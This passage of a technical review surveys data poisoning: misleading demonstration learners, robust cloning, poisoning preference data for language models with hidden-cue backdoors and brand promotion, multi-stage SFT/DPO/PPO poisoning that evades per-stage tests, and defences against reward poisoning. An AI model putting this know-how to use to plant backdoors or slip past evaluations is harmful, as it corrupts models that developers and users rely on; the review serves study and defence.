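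Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, add small disturbances to the inputs of trained systems, so their attacks are a form of evasion. They found most cloning methods highly vulnerable, even to disturbances designed for a different algorithm. They describe the vulnerability of learning from demonstrations as underexplored. Neither paper computes the smallest set of demonstrations that would give a learner a false goal.

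### Learners who expect to be taught

The number of demonstrations an attacker needs depends heavily on what the learner believes about its teacher. Suppose there are two possible goals. Goal A permits only action a, while goal B permits a or b equally. The true goal is B, and an attacker who wants the learner to believe the goal is A demonstrates a repeatedly.

A *literal* learner treats each demonstration as ordinary good behaviour. Someone with goal A would always do a, and someone with goal B would do it half the time, so seeing a favours A by 2 to 1. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the learner would then give A a probability of 2/3. After seeing b, it would give B a probability of 1.

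A *pedagogic* learner assumes that the teacher has anticipated this reasoning and picked an informative example. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, model such a teacher as choosing each demonstration in proportion to the probability that a literal learner would then assign to the true goal. If the goal is B, a literal learner would assign it a probability of 1/3 after seeing a and 1 after seeing b, so the teacher shows a with probability 1/4 and b with probability 3/4. If the goal is A, the teacher can only show a. Seeing a now favours A by 4 to 1, because a helpful teacher with goal B would probably have shown b.

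The learner might also assume a more selective teacher, who chooses in proportion to the square of the literal learner's probability. With goal B, the weights for a and b are then 1/9 and 1, so the teacher shows a only a tenth of the time. Seeing a therefore favours A by 10 to 1.

If the learner starts with odds of 50 to 1 in favour of B, the attacker has to supply enough evidence to overcome them.

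| What the learner assumes | Evidence for A from each demonstration of a | False demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | 2 to 1 | 6 |
| Teacher chooses in proportion to the literal learner's probability | 4 to 1 | 3 |
| Teacher chooses in proportion to its square | 10 to 1 | 2 |

The first learner needs six demonstrations because 2⁵ is 32, while 2⁶ is 64. These figures are illustrative and assume that the learner treats each demonstration as a separate choice and that the attacker supplies every demonstration. A single honest demonstration of b would rule out goal A, because A never permits b.

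One demonstration has less effect on a learner that allows for mistakes. Suppose a literal learner assigns a 5% probability to someone with goal A doing b by accident. Each demonstration of a then favours A by 1.9 to 1, and the attacker needs seven of them. If the learner also sees one honest demonstration of b, which favours B by 10 to 1, the attacker needs ten.

Brown and Niekum built an IRL learner that makes a similar assumption. It starts from Bayesian IRL, which assigns each possible reward function a probability based on how well it explains the demonstrated actions. It then multiplies that probability by exp(−λ × gap), where the gap compares how informative the demonstrations are with how informative the best set of the same size would be if that reward were true. With λ = 0, this is ordinary Bayesian IRL. In a simulation where a robot sorted balls into bins, the modified version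 learned faster from well-chosen demonstrations.

The same assumption makes omissions more effective as an attack. The learner assigns less probability to a reward function if a helpful teacher with that reward would have shown something else. An attacker can therefore reduce the learner's belief in the true reward by giving correct but uninformative demonstrations, which would leave an ordinary Bayesian learner undecided.

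### Misjudging an honest teacher

Pedagogic learners can go wrong without any attacker, simply because people are not always trying to teach. Milli and Dragan ask which mistake is worse: treating an ordinary demonstrator as a teacher, or treating a teacher as an ordinary demonstrator. They prove that the first is at least as bad in any task where the person and the learner share the same payoff. With U for that payoff, the ranking is

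U(pedagogic person, pedagogic learner) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal learner) ≥ U(literal person, literal learner) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic learner).

The first and last inequalities hold because each learner responds as well as possible to the person it expects. The middle inequality holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal learner as a literal person would.

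In the two-goal example, suppose B is three times as likely as A at the start, and the learner sees one honest demonstration before guessing the more probable goal. A literal learner always guesses B, because seeing a favors A by only 2 to 1, which cannot overcome the initial odds of 3 to 1 for B. It is right 75% of the time, whether the person is literal or pedagogic. A pedagogic learner guesses A whenever it sees a. It is right 81% of the time with a pedagogic person but only 62.5% with a literal one, who shows a in half the cases where the goal is B.

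Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations that other researchers had collected from 60 people. Each person steered through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. In half of the conditions, participants earned points only for their own route. In the others, they knew that a second person would learn from their route and that they would earn that person's points too.

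As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner did worse with ordinary demonstrators than the literal learner did with teachers. It also did slightly worse than the literal learner when people were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers that followed the model exactly, the pedagogic learner did better.

Part of the explanation may be that people teach in different ways. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal one for only 70% of the participants who were asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still above the literal learner's. Other differences between the model and real people must therefore have mattered. A learner whose model allowed for a mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's actions much better but was no better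 at guessing their goals. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict behaviour more accurately overall while being worse at telling one goal from another.

The ranking need not hold for attacks, because an attacker and a learner do not share a payoff. The two-goal example is consistent with the ranking, since it takes fewer false demonstrations to mislead the pedagogic learner, but it is a single case.

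### Cloning that tolerates corrupted demonstrations

One possible defence is to limit the influence of any small part of the data. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) do this for behavioural cloning in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*. They assume an attacker can replace up to a fraction ε of the recorded state-action pairs with anything. Ordinary cloning chooses the policy π that minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over the data, and a few extreme records can shift that average a lot.

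Robust Behavior Cloning replaces the average loss with a *median of means*. It divides the data at random into batches, averages the loss within each batch, and takes the median of those averages. Each batch may contain at most 1/(3ε) records, where ε is the fraction of records that are corrupt. If 10% of 60,000 records are corrupt, batches of three give 20,000 batches, and the 6,000 corrupt records can spoil at most 6,000 of them. The size limit keeps at least two-thirds of the batches clean, so the median stays within the range of the clean batches' averages.

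The version with a guarantee compares the policy with a rival, π′, and solves

minimise over π, maximise over π′: median over batches of [loss of π − loss of π′].

A policy does well on this measure if no rival fits the median batch much better. The problem is generally not convex, so Liu and colleagues use a heuristic. In each round they shuffle the data into new batches, find the median batch, and use it to adjust π to reduce the difference and π′ to increase it.

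Liu and colleagues define the problem for any ε below one half. However, a batch must contain at least one record, so the limit on batch size works only if ε is at most one third. They assume that the policy comes from a finite set Π that includes the expert's own policy. With high probability, the average squared distance between the learned and expert policies is then at most a constant times

log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ,

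where N is the number of records and δ sets the probability that the guarantee fails. The distance is total variation, which is 0 for identical choices and 1 for choices that never coincide. The first term is the same as for ordinary cloning on clean data, and it shrinks as N grows. The second, τ, is the final value of the minimisation problem. One part of it is proportional to ε and the rest comes from solving the problem imperfectly, so more data cannot remove it while the corruption fraction stays the same.

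For total reward, the bound is proportional to √(log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ)/(1 − γ)², which is weak when future rewards count heavily. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total. But if τ is 0.01, the τ term alone brings the bound to 1,000, leaving aside the unstated constant.

The average distance can also hide a targeted attack. Suppose a car is at a red light in 1% of the records. An attacker who controls slightly more than half of those records, or about 0.5% of the data, can make running the light the most common action demonstrated there. If the learned policy were wrong at every red light but matched the expert everywhere else, its average squared distance from the expert would be 0.01, which a guarantee with τ at 0.01 would not rule out.

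Liu and colleagues corrupted records at random rather than testing an attack of this kind. They took 60,000 records from trained agents controlling four simulated robots and replaced the actions in up to 20% of the records with either extreme or random values. Ordinary cloning failed badly on the corrupted data. Robust Behavior Cloning did almost as well on it as ordinary cloning does on clean data, and better than an earlier method that gives less weight to actions its current policy is unlikely to take. It kept this advantage when Liu and colleagues fixed the corruption at 15% and varied the number of records from 5,000 to 80,000.

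The paper describes the robust method's running time as comparable to that of ordinary cloning, but in its experiments the robust method took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to reach 95% of the expert's performance. On Hopper, it took 368 seconds, compared with 88 for ordinary cloning.

### Judging the teacher along with the lesson

Robust cloning needs a majority of honest data, so it does not help a learner whose only teacher is dishonest. Such a learner can instead try to infer whether the teacher is honest. Shafto and colleagues (2012) proposed a model of epistemic trust in which a learner infers a teacher's knowledge and helpfulness together with what the teacher is trying to convey.

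A simplified calculation with the two goals shows how such doubt limits an attack. Suppose the pedagogic learner from the second row of the table believes that its teacher is helpful with probability h. Otherwise the teacher wants it to believe in A and always shows a. After n demonstrations of a, the evidence for A over B is

1 / [h × (1/4)ⁿ + (1 − h)].

With h = 1, this is 4ⁿ, as before. For any smaller h, it cannot exceed 1/(1 − h), because a deceiver would also supply endless demonstrations of a. If h is 0.9, the limit is 10 to 1, so no number of demonstrations can overcome prior odds of 50 to 1. If h is 0.99, the limit is 100 to 1, and the attacker can overcome those odds with four demonstrations instead of three.

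If the true goal were A, an honest teacher would also show a every time, and the learner would see the same data. At h = 0.99 the honest teacher therefore also needs one extra demonstration, and at h = 0.9 it too can never convince the learner. The learner can distinguish the two cases only with information from elsewhere, such as the teacher's past record or a second teacher.

Suppose two teachers each have an independent 90% chance of being helpful. Three demonstrations of a from one and two from the other give evidence of about 56 to 1, which is enough. The learner therefore needs five demonstrations from these teachers, compared with three from a single teacher it trusted completely. An attacker could still succeed with five demonstrations by posing as both teachers, if the learner believed the two accounts belonged to different people.

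## Poisoned preference data in language model experiments

Researchers who test preference poisoning usually alter part of a public dataset of human comparisons. They then train one language model on the altered data and another on the original, and compare the two. Most have used HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022. Each entry contains a conversation with an AI assistant and two possible replies, one of which a person marked as more helpful or less harmful. A successful experiment shows that an attack of a given size can work, but showing that every smaller attack would fail requires a proof.

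### Promoting an answer or a brand

The early experiments tested whether an attacker could promote particular answers. Wu and colleagues studied an attacker who can only flip labels, using simulated robots, Atari games, product recommendations and a safety reward model based on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In the safety task, flipping 0.3% of the labels succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Many of their other attacks did as well after flipping 1% to 10%. They chose which labels to flip using either an optimisation method or simpler rules based on similarity to the target. Neither approach was best in every task, and the simpler rules sometimes did much better. The poisoned safety reward model also markedly affected language models trained with it.

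RLHFPoison, an attack by Wang and colleagues from the same period, had a more benign goal. According to Baumgärtner and colleagues, the attack flipped selected labels so that the reward model would favour longer answers, and the language model trained with it then wrote longer answers.

Baumgärtner and colleagues added comparisons instead of flipping labels. They wanted a model to mention one of six names, such as Coca-Cola or Shell, favourably or unfavourably. They added 2,000 comparisons to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, equal to 4.6% of it, and 3,500, or 1%, to a set of 349,000 comparisons based on Reddit votes. The planted answers closely resembled genuine ones. The team also put some of them into the data for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

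The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the language model had 11 billion. Baumgärtner and colleagues tested the reward model on pairs, each with a planted answer and the genuine answer that people had preferred. On average across the six names, the poisoned reward models favoured the planted answer 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset and sentiment. Clean reward models did so 14% to 67% of the time.

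The language model then went through three rounds of best-of-N training. For each prompt, it wrote 32 answers, the reward model picked the best one, and the language model learned to imitate it. This method can amplify a small bias. If a model mentions Coca-Cola in 5% of its answers, the chance that at least one of 32 independent answers mentions it is 81%, and a poisoned reward model is likely to pick one that does.

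Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the intended mentions became more frequent and appeared in at least 10% of answers after three rounds. By this standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts to plant praise, at least 95% of the final answers contained it, while in five of the 12 attempts to plant criticism, 3% or less of the final answers did.

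### Random and selected flips

An attacker who can choose which labels to flip may need to flip far fewer. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this for DPO on three 7-billion-parameter models (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma), using 42,537 comparisons from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Most of their attacks created a backdoor that made the model give harmful answers only when the prompt contained a hidden cue. Several other research groups have used hidden cues to switch off a model's safeguards in the laboratory.

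Pathmanathan and colleagues report that flipping the most influential 0.5% of the labels, or about 212, had a similar effect to flipping 4% to 5% at random. The table shows two of their measures for Llama 2 after five passes through the data. One is GPT-4's rating of how harmful the answers were, from 1 to 5. The other is how much the cue lowered the score that a clean reward model gave the answers.

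| Labels flipped | GPT-4 rating | Fall in clean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, random | 2.26 | 0.08 |
| 0.5%, selected | 3.42 | 2.46 |
| 4%, random | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| 4%, selected | 4.24 | 5.55 |
| 5%, random | 2.93 | 4.26 |

Selection clearly made an attack of the same size more effective. The claim that poisoning 0.5% of the data can match poisoning 4% to 5% is less certain, because it holds for GPT-4's ratings but not for the clean reward model's scores. The match also depends on how long the model trains. After two passes, GPT-4 rated the 0.5% attack at 2.09 and the two larger random attacks at 2.45 and 2.93.

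To find the influential labels, the attacker in these experiments needs a copy of the model trained on clean data. The most influential labels for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for Mistral and Gemma, whose top 0.5% overlapped by 22%. An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will train would probably lose much of the benefit of choosing labels by influence.

Selection may also help less in RLHF with a separate reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that earlier researchers gained nothing from one selection method when they trained the language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for the second stage of RLHF.

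Without a hidden cue, the attacks had to flip many more labels. On Mistral, flipping a selected 25% of labels had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Flipping half the labels at random removes all information about what people preferred, so the selected flips did roughly as much damage as removing the harmlessness training.

The 0.3% that was enough for Wu and colleagues is far below this 25% because their attacker could concentrate the flips on labels that affect a few chosen answers. An attacker who wants a model to be more harmful on every subject has to outweigh honest labels across the whole dataset. The percentage of poisoned labels alone is therefore a poor measure of how vulnerable preference training is.

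### How the effect grows with the poisoned share

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison in *PoisonBench*, with 22 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. In the first attack, they altered 3% of HH-RLHF so that a model would mention a brand, a politician or a political issue when a cue appeared. In the second, they altered 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, so that the cue would make answers worse on one of those qualities. Here they prioritized pairs of answers with similar overall quality, because a flipped label is less conspicuous there.

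The effect depended on both the model and the cue. Averaged over four targets, the first attack raised the share of answers that mentioned the target by 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. With the same model, target and amount of poisoned data, changing the cue moved the result from 5 points to 97. A ranking of models based on one cue may therefore not hold for others.

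Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the target's frequency rose roughly in a straight line. For Llama-3-8B and the brand Tesla, the line was

log f = 143.37 × r − 7.41,

where f is the fraction of answers that mention Tesla and r is the fraction of the data that is poisoned. Assuming natural logarithms, each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The equation gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poisoned data, 4.5% at a share of 3%, and 79% at a share of 5%.

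Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can have a substantial effect. Under the equation in this example, however, poisoning 0.1% of the data would raise the frequency only from 0.06% to 0.07%. Growth of this kind is slow at first and very fast later, but it must level off because a frequency cannot exceed 100%. For the same model and a politician's name, the fitted line, which fits the data less well, passes 100% at a poisoned share of about 2.7%.

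A planted behaviour can also spread to cues that were not in the training data. In one test, Fu and colleagues used dates as the cue and planted unhelpful behaviour for two years. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27 for those years. It was also low for the next two years, at 28 and 32, although neither had appeared in training. Earlier years were unaffected.

### What ordinary quality scores reveal

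Developers routinely test a reward model on comparisons kept out of its training data. In the experiment by Baumgärtner and colleagues, this test did not detect the attack, although the poisoned reward models strongly favoured the planted answers.

*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) tests larger and less subtle attacks, carried out by a dishonest provider of training software. When a customer supplies a preference dataset for reducing hate speech, the software finds the comparisons that involve hate speech, flips some or all of their labels, and trains on the result. It doesn't tamper with unrelated tasks, so it looks like ordinary training software to customers with those tasks.

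Entezami and Naseh used 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a quarter of which contained hate speech. They flipped 25% to 100% of the hate speech comparisons, or about 6% to 25% of the 6,192. The table compares the test accuracy of their two small reward models with the results from Baumgärtner and colleagues.

| Experiment | Reward model | Poisoned share | Clean accuracy | Poisoned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
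| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Reddit | FLAN-T5 XL | 1% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, HH-RLHF | FLAN-T5 XL | 4.6% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Entezami and Naseh | GPT-2 small | 6% | 66.7% | 65.6% |
| Entezami and Naseh | GPT-2 small | 25% | 66.7% | 63.4% |
| Entezami and Naseh | DistilBERT | 6% | 65.7% | 63.7% |
| Entezami and Naseh | DistilBERT | 25% | 65.7% | 59.1% |

Even when the software reversed every label on hate speech, accuracy fell by only 3 to 7 percentage points. A real customer would see only the lower figure, with no clean model to compare it to. On a test set of 2,300 comparisons, about the size that Baumgärtner and colleagues used for HH-RLHF, chance alone typically moves an accuracy of 70% by about one point.

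Entezami and Naseh then used PPO to train three versions of GPT-2, with 117 to 762 million parameters, and scored their answers with a clean reward model. The scores shifted even when the software had flipped only a quarter of the hate-speech labels, but not in the same way for every model. The scores are weak evidence of how harmful the answers were, because the clean reward models matched only about two-thirds of the test labels. Entezami and Naseh say that human judges would be more reliable and that larger models have not yet been tested.

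Accuracy is a blunt measure partly because people's labels contain many errors and disagreements. In an experiment for *RLTHF* (2025), a method for directing human effort to the comparisons that most need it, a model's judgments conflicted with 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF. DPO produced better results after researchers reversed all of these labels, which suggests that many of them had been wrong. The smallest effective attack by Pathmanathan and colleagues altered about 212 of 42,537 comparisons. At the 25% rate, a developer who checked every conflicting label in that dataset would have to read more than 10,000 comparisons.

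Tests of the finished language model can also miss an attack if the planted behaviour depends on a cue. Without the cue, most of the models that Fu and colleagues poisoned mentioned the target at a rate within 2 percentage points of a clean model's. The main exception was Llama-2-13B, whose rate for one brand name changed by 16 points.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapts the training procedure from *PoisonBench* and reaches a similar result. Researchers poisoned 10% of the comparisons from HH-RLHF so that a model would express a negative attitude towards AI on related prompts, even if the user hadn't asked for an opinion. After DPO, both models tested did this more often, yet both still improved on a benchmark for the qualities that HH-RLHF is meant to teach. The models assigned higher probabilities to the planted answers, but this preference only partly carried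 over to the answers they wrote for new prompts.

Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their most successful attacks made the model mention the target in almost every answer, even when the target was irrelevant to the question. Their reward model's accuracy did not reveal these attacks, but anyone who read a few answers would have noticed them.

### Poison in more than one training stage

A language model usually learns from several datasets in turn, and an attacker may be able to poison more than one. Baumgärtner and colleagues saw signs that this matters when they used a clean reward model to rank answers from a poisoned language model. The reward model rarely picked the planted answers unless they were already the majority.

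Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied the interaction directly on newer models, Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. They poisoned the data for supervised fine-tuning, the preference data, or both. The attack created a backdoor, and they measured how often the model gave a harmful answer when the cue was present. The preference data came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and they chose the poisoned examples at random.

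The table shows results for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, after fine-tuning and then DPO. The first column gives the poisoned share of the fine-tuning examples in which the model should refuse a request.

| Poisoned refusals | Poisoned comparisons | Harmful answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Preference training on unpoisoned comparisons made the backdoor from the first stage disappear. The backdoor came back when some of the comparisons were also poisoned, so the unpoisoned training had suppressed it without removing it. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a fixed budget does better by splitting it between the two stages, though the last row shows that not every split works.

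Sanderson and colleagues calculate the budget by adding the percentages, but these refer to datasets of very different sizes. Half a percent of the 4,500 refusals is about 23 examples. If they used all 42,537 comparisons in the harmlessness data, 1% is about 425. The split attack in the third row would then alter about 448 examples, compared with 638 for the attack on comparisons alone. Splitting would therefore have a larger advantage when the budget is counted in examples rather than percentages.

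Training with PPO was harder to corrupt. Poisoning up to 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect on its own, and the same was true of poisoning the fine-tuning data. But poisoning 2% of the refusals and 5% of the comparisons together produced a strong backdoor in the larger models. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion", because testing each stage in isolation would suggest that the system was safe. The term fits DPO less well, because poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons alone was enough for a success rate above 90%.

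The two parts of the attack worked together when they used the same cue. Sanderson and colleagues also tested two independent attackers with different cues on Llama-3 8B. With DPO, each cue had its own effect. When both appeared in a prompt, the cue from the later stage dominated. With PPO, neither cue had much effect, although the poisoned share of the comparisons was lower in this test, at 3%. The greater danger therefore seems to come from one attacker who can reach two datasets, or from attackers who coordinate.

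When a model went through fine-tuning, then DPO, then PPO, clean DPO data largely suppressed a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, and a poisoned reward model could no longer revive it. A backdoor planted during DPO was more persistent and survived into the PPO stage.

### Whether larger models resist better

The experiments give little reason to think that larger models are safer. Fu and colleagues describe the effect of size as mixed, based mainly on the attack that promotes a name. The table gives their average results for six model families, with sizes in billions of parameters. The third column shows the increase in mentions of the target, in percentage points, and the last column shows the fall in the targeted quality, as measured by a separate reward model.

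| Family | Sizes | More mentions | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78, 54 | 16, 23, 27, 28, 31, 33 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4, 14 | 37, 82 | 24, 29 |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 10, 15 | 13, 17 |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 11, 9 | 20, 25 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6, 9 | 2, 1 | 24, 27 |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13 | 67, 12 | 20, 24 |

The third column has no consistent pattern. In the last column, the larger model lost more in every family, and in Qwen-2.5 the loss grew with each of the five increases in size. This may be partly because larger models start with higher scores, which can fall further.

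Sanderson and colleagues found a similar tendency with PPO. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, resisted the combined attack completely, while the larger models did not. But using a smaller reward model does not solve the problem, since Baumgärtner and colleagues found that a version with 770 million parameters was still vulnerable. The largest model in any of these experiments has 32 billion parameters, so it is not known how the biggest commercial models would respond.

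### Training without preference labels

Some training does not use human preferences. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a reward function scores them, and the model learns to produce more answers like those that scored above the rest. For a mathematics problem, the reward can come from a program that checks the result. Sanderson and colleagues argue that this kind of training is essentially immune to preference poisoning because it has no preference labels to corrupt, but they did not test this.

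The protection comes from the automatic check rather than from GRPO, which can also use a reward model trained on human comparisons. The check protects against only one type of attack, because someone could still poison the rewards directly by altering the checking program or its list of correct answers. Developers also still need preference data or some other form of judgement for the many qualities, such as tact, that no simple program can check.

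Sanderson and colleagues assume that a single trusted provider runs the training. They note an exception for decentralised training, in which many separate computers generate the answers. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen showed in 2025 that an attacker who controls some of these computers can poison GRPO by contributing malicious answers.

### Evidence of real attacks

In every experiment, the researchers poisoned the data themselves, on models they had trained for the purpose. The attack routes that Wu and colleagues list are hypothetical. The experiments show that an attacker with access to the data could change a model's behaviour, but not how often anyone has tried.

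## Defences for agents that receive poisoned rewards

An agent that trains on poisoned rewards never sees the true ones, so it can't check its policy against them. To protect itself, it has to assume something about the attack. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes that the attacker has an unlimited budget but makes the smallest change, in Euclidean norm, that makes the target policy optimal by a margin of ε. Because this attacker never changes the rewards more than necessary, the agent can use the poisoned rewards to narrow down what the true ones were.

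### Working backwards from the smallest attack

In the earlier one-state example, the two actions have true rewards of 1.0 and 0.2. To make the second action appear better by 0.1, the attacker changes the rewards the agent receives to 0.55 and 0.65. An agent that maximizes the poisoned rewards picks the second action and earns a true reward of 0.2.

An agent that knows the margin will notice that the second action leads by exactly 0.1, as it would after an attack. The smallest attack lowers one reward and raises the other by the same amount, so the true rewards must be

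0.55 + α and 0.65 − α, for some α ≥ 0.

If there was no attack, α is 0. Here it is 0.45, but the agent can't know that. If it picks the first action with probability p, its expected true reward is

0.65 − 0.1p + (2p − 1)α.

When p is below ½, the last term is negative, and a large enough α makes the result arbitrarily bad. When p is at least ½, the worst case is α = 0, which leaves 0.65 − 0.1p. This is highest at p = ½, so the best defence picks each action half the time. It earns an average true reward of 0.6 whatever α is, because the two true rewards always add up to 1.2.

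The defended agent earns 0.6, three times the naive agent's reward but well short of the 1.0 it would earn by always picking the first action, which is the best one. If nobody had tampered with the rewards, however, always picking that action would earn only 0.55. Banihashem and colleagues maximise the guaranteed minimum, so they prefer the certain 0.6.

For a general environment, with R̂ for the rewards the agent sees, the problem is

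maximise over π: the lowest ρ(π, R) among all rewards R that the smallest attack would turn into R̂.

The agent can work out the target policy, which is simply the optimal policy under R̂. It then looks for suspects, meaning neighbours of the target policy that trail it by exactly ε. The attacker has no reason to push a neighbour further down than that, so any neighbour that trails by more did not need pushing. Let ψ(π) list the discounted share of time that policy π spends on each state-action pair. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the true rewards must have the form

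R = R̂ + sum over suspects i of αᵢ × [ψ(suspect i) − ψ(π†)], with every αᵢ ≥ 0.

The best defence is the policy with the highest score under R̂ that also satisfies

[ψ(suspect i) − ψ(π†)] · ψ(π) ≥ 0 for every suspect i.

In the one-state example, this condition requires the agent to pick the first action at least as often as the second. The problem is a linear program, so standard software solves it quickly. Solving it for a chain of 100 states took 1.83 seconds on average, compared with 0.13 seconds for computing the attack. The agent must know the transition probabilities exactly.

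### What the defence guarantees

The first guarantee is that the defence policy π_D never does worse in reality than it appears to do:

ρ(π_D, R) ≥ ρ(π_D, R̂).

The agent can compute the right-hand side, so it knows a minimum for its true score. A naive agent has no such minimum.

The second guarantee limits how much the agent loses compared with the best policy. Let L(π) be the true score of the best policy minus the true score of π, and let g be the amount by which π_D trails the target policy under the poisoned rewards. Then

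L(π_D) ≤ max{ g, k × [L(π†) + ε] + g − ε }.

The factor k is less than 1 and depends on how much the agent's actions influence which states it visits. If they have no influence, k is one half. In the one-state example, the naive agent loses 0.8 and g is 0.05, so the bound is ½ × 0.9 + 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.4, which equals the defence's actual loss.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that no defence can improve on the factor of one half in general. When the attacker could have lowered the reward of any of many actions, the agent can't tell which one it was. Suppose ten actions tie for second place after the attacker has lowered the reward of one of them by a large amount x and raised the target action's reward by x. The naive agent loses about 2x. An agent that avoids the target and spreads its choices evenly over the ten actions picks the right one a tenth of the time and loses about 0.9x, or 45%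 as much. With more tied actions, this share approaches 50%.

The second guarantee holds only if, for every suspect, the product in the linear program's constraint is at least as large for π_D as for the target policy. This condition is met when actions have little influence on which states the agent visits. If it fails for even one suspect, the defence can do arbitrarily worse than the naive agent, depending on the true rewards, though the first guarantee still applies.

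In the four-state chain that Rakhsha and colleagues used, the optimal policy had a true score of 0.34 and the attacker's target policy had a true score of −0.42. The defence's policy scored 0.03. It differed from the target policy in only one state, where it went left 94% of the time while the target policy always went right.

### When the agent does not know the margin

An agent that doesn't know the attacker's margin can set an upper limit on it. The agent then measures the target policy's smallest lead over any neighbour and, if that lead is within the limit, treats it as the margin. Otherwise, it concludes that the rewards are not poisoned and adopts the policy that is optimal under them. If there was an attack and the limit is high enough, the agent adopts the same policy as it would if it knew the margin.

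A limit that is too low gives no protection. If the limit is 0.2 and the attacker chooses a margin of 0.3, the agent sees rewards of 0.45 and 0.75, trusts them, and earns 0.2. The larger margin increases the attack's Euclidean norm only from 0.64 to 0.78. But a high limit reduces what the agent earns when the rewards are honest. If 0.55 and 0.65 were the true rewards, an agent that split its choices evenly would earn 0.6 instead of 0.65.

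Banihashem and colleagues tested different margins and limits in the nine-state navigation task and an 18-state grid. The defence clearly outperformed the target policy in both, provided the limit was at least as high as the margin.

### Attackers who do not minimise the change

Both guarantees depend on the attacker behaving as assumed. Suppose the attacker in the one-state example leaves the first reward at 1.0 and raises the second from 0.2 to 1.1. The second action now appears better by 0.1, so the agent chooses each action half the time. It expects an average reward of at least 1.05 but earns 0.6. If the second action's true reward had been −10, the agent would have received the same poisoned rewards and earned an average of −4.5.

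A decoy action can make a defended agent earn less than a naive one. Suppose there is a third action that truly earns 0, and the attacker changes the rewards to 0.5 for the first action, 0.65 for the target and 0.55 for the third. The third action then trails the target by exactly 0.1, while the first trails by 0.15. The agent therefore suspects only the third action, splits its choices between that and the target, and earns 0.1, half as much as a naive agent. This attack has size 0.87, while the smallest attack has size 0.64.

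In the journal version of the paper, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023) work out what an agent can guarantee if it knows less about how the attacker measures cost.

| What the agent knows about the attacker's cost | Can it guarantee a minimum score? | Finding the best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Not applicable |
| It is some ℓₚ norm with finite p | Yes | NP-hard |
| It is the ℓ∞ norm | Not in every environment | NP-hard |
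| It is the ℓ₂ (Euclidean) norm | Yes | Efficient |
| It is the ℓ₁ norm | Yes | Efficient |

Under the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker can make other changes up to the size of the largest one without making the attack any larger, and so destroy the evidence. For the second row, a simple defence works but may not be the best. The agent rules out the target action in every state and picks the remaining policy with the highest apparent score. That policy's true score is at least as high as its apparent score. Against the attacker who raised only the second reward, this agent would pick the first action and earn 1.0. The decoy would still fool it, because that attack is not the smallest in any of these norms.

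Random noise also weakens the defence, because the agent identifies suspects by a lead that exactly equals the margin. When Banihashem and colleagues added noise to the poisoned rewards, the agent missed some suspects and its score fell, though it still did better than with no defence. Treating any lead within 0.1 of the margin as a match helped, but without noise it could produce false suspects and lower the score.

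### Learning which margin to assume

If the attacker strikes repeatedly, the agent can learn from experience which margin to assume. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) models this as a game of T rounds, each with a new true reward function. In each round, the attacker picks a margin and poisons the rewards, while the defender picks a margin to assume from D candidates. The defender computes its policy and then learns that policy's true score. For example, a shop might retrain its recommender every week on suspect ratings and then count its actual profit.

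The attacker also learns. It sees the true rewards, and after each round it sees the defender's policy, its choice of margin and the probabilities behind that choice. The defender therefore has to choose at random. Its algorithm, Exp3-DARP, gradually raises the probability of candidates that have led to good scores. Regret here means the total score of the best single candidate in hindsight minus the defender's total score, and it is at most a constant times

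√(T × D × ln D).

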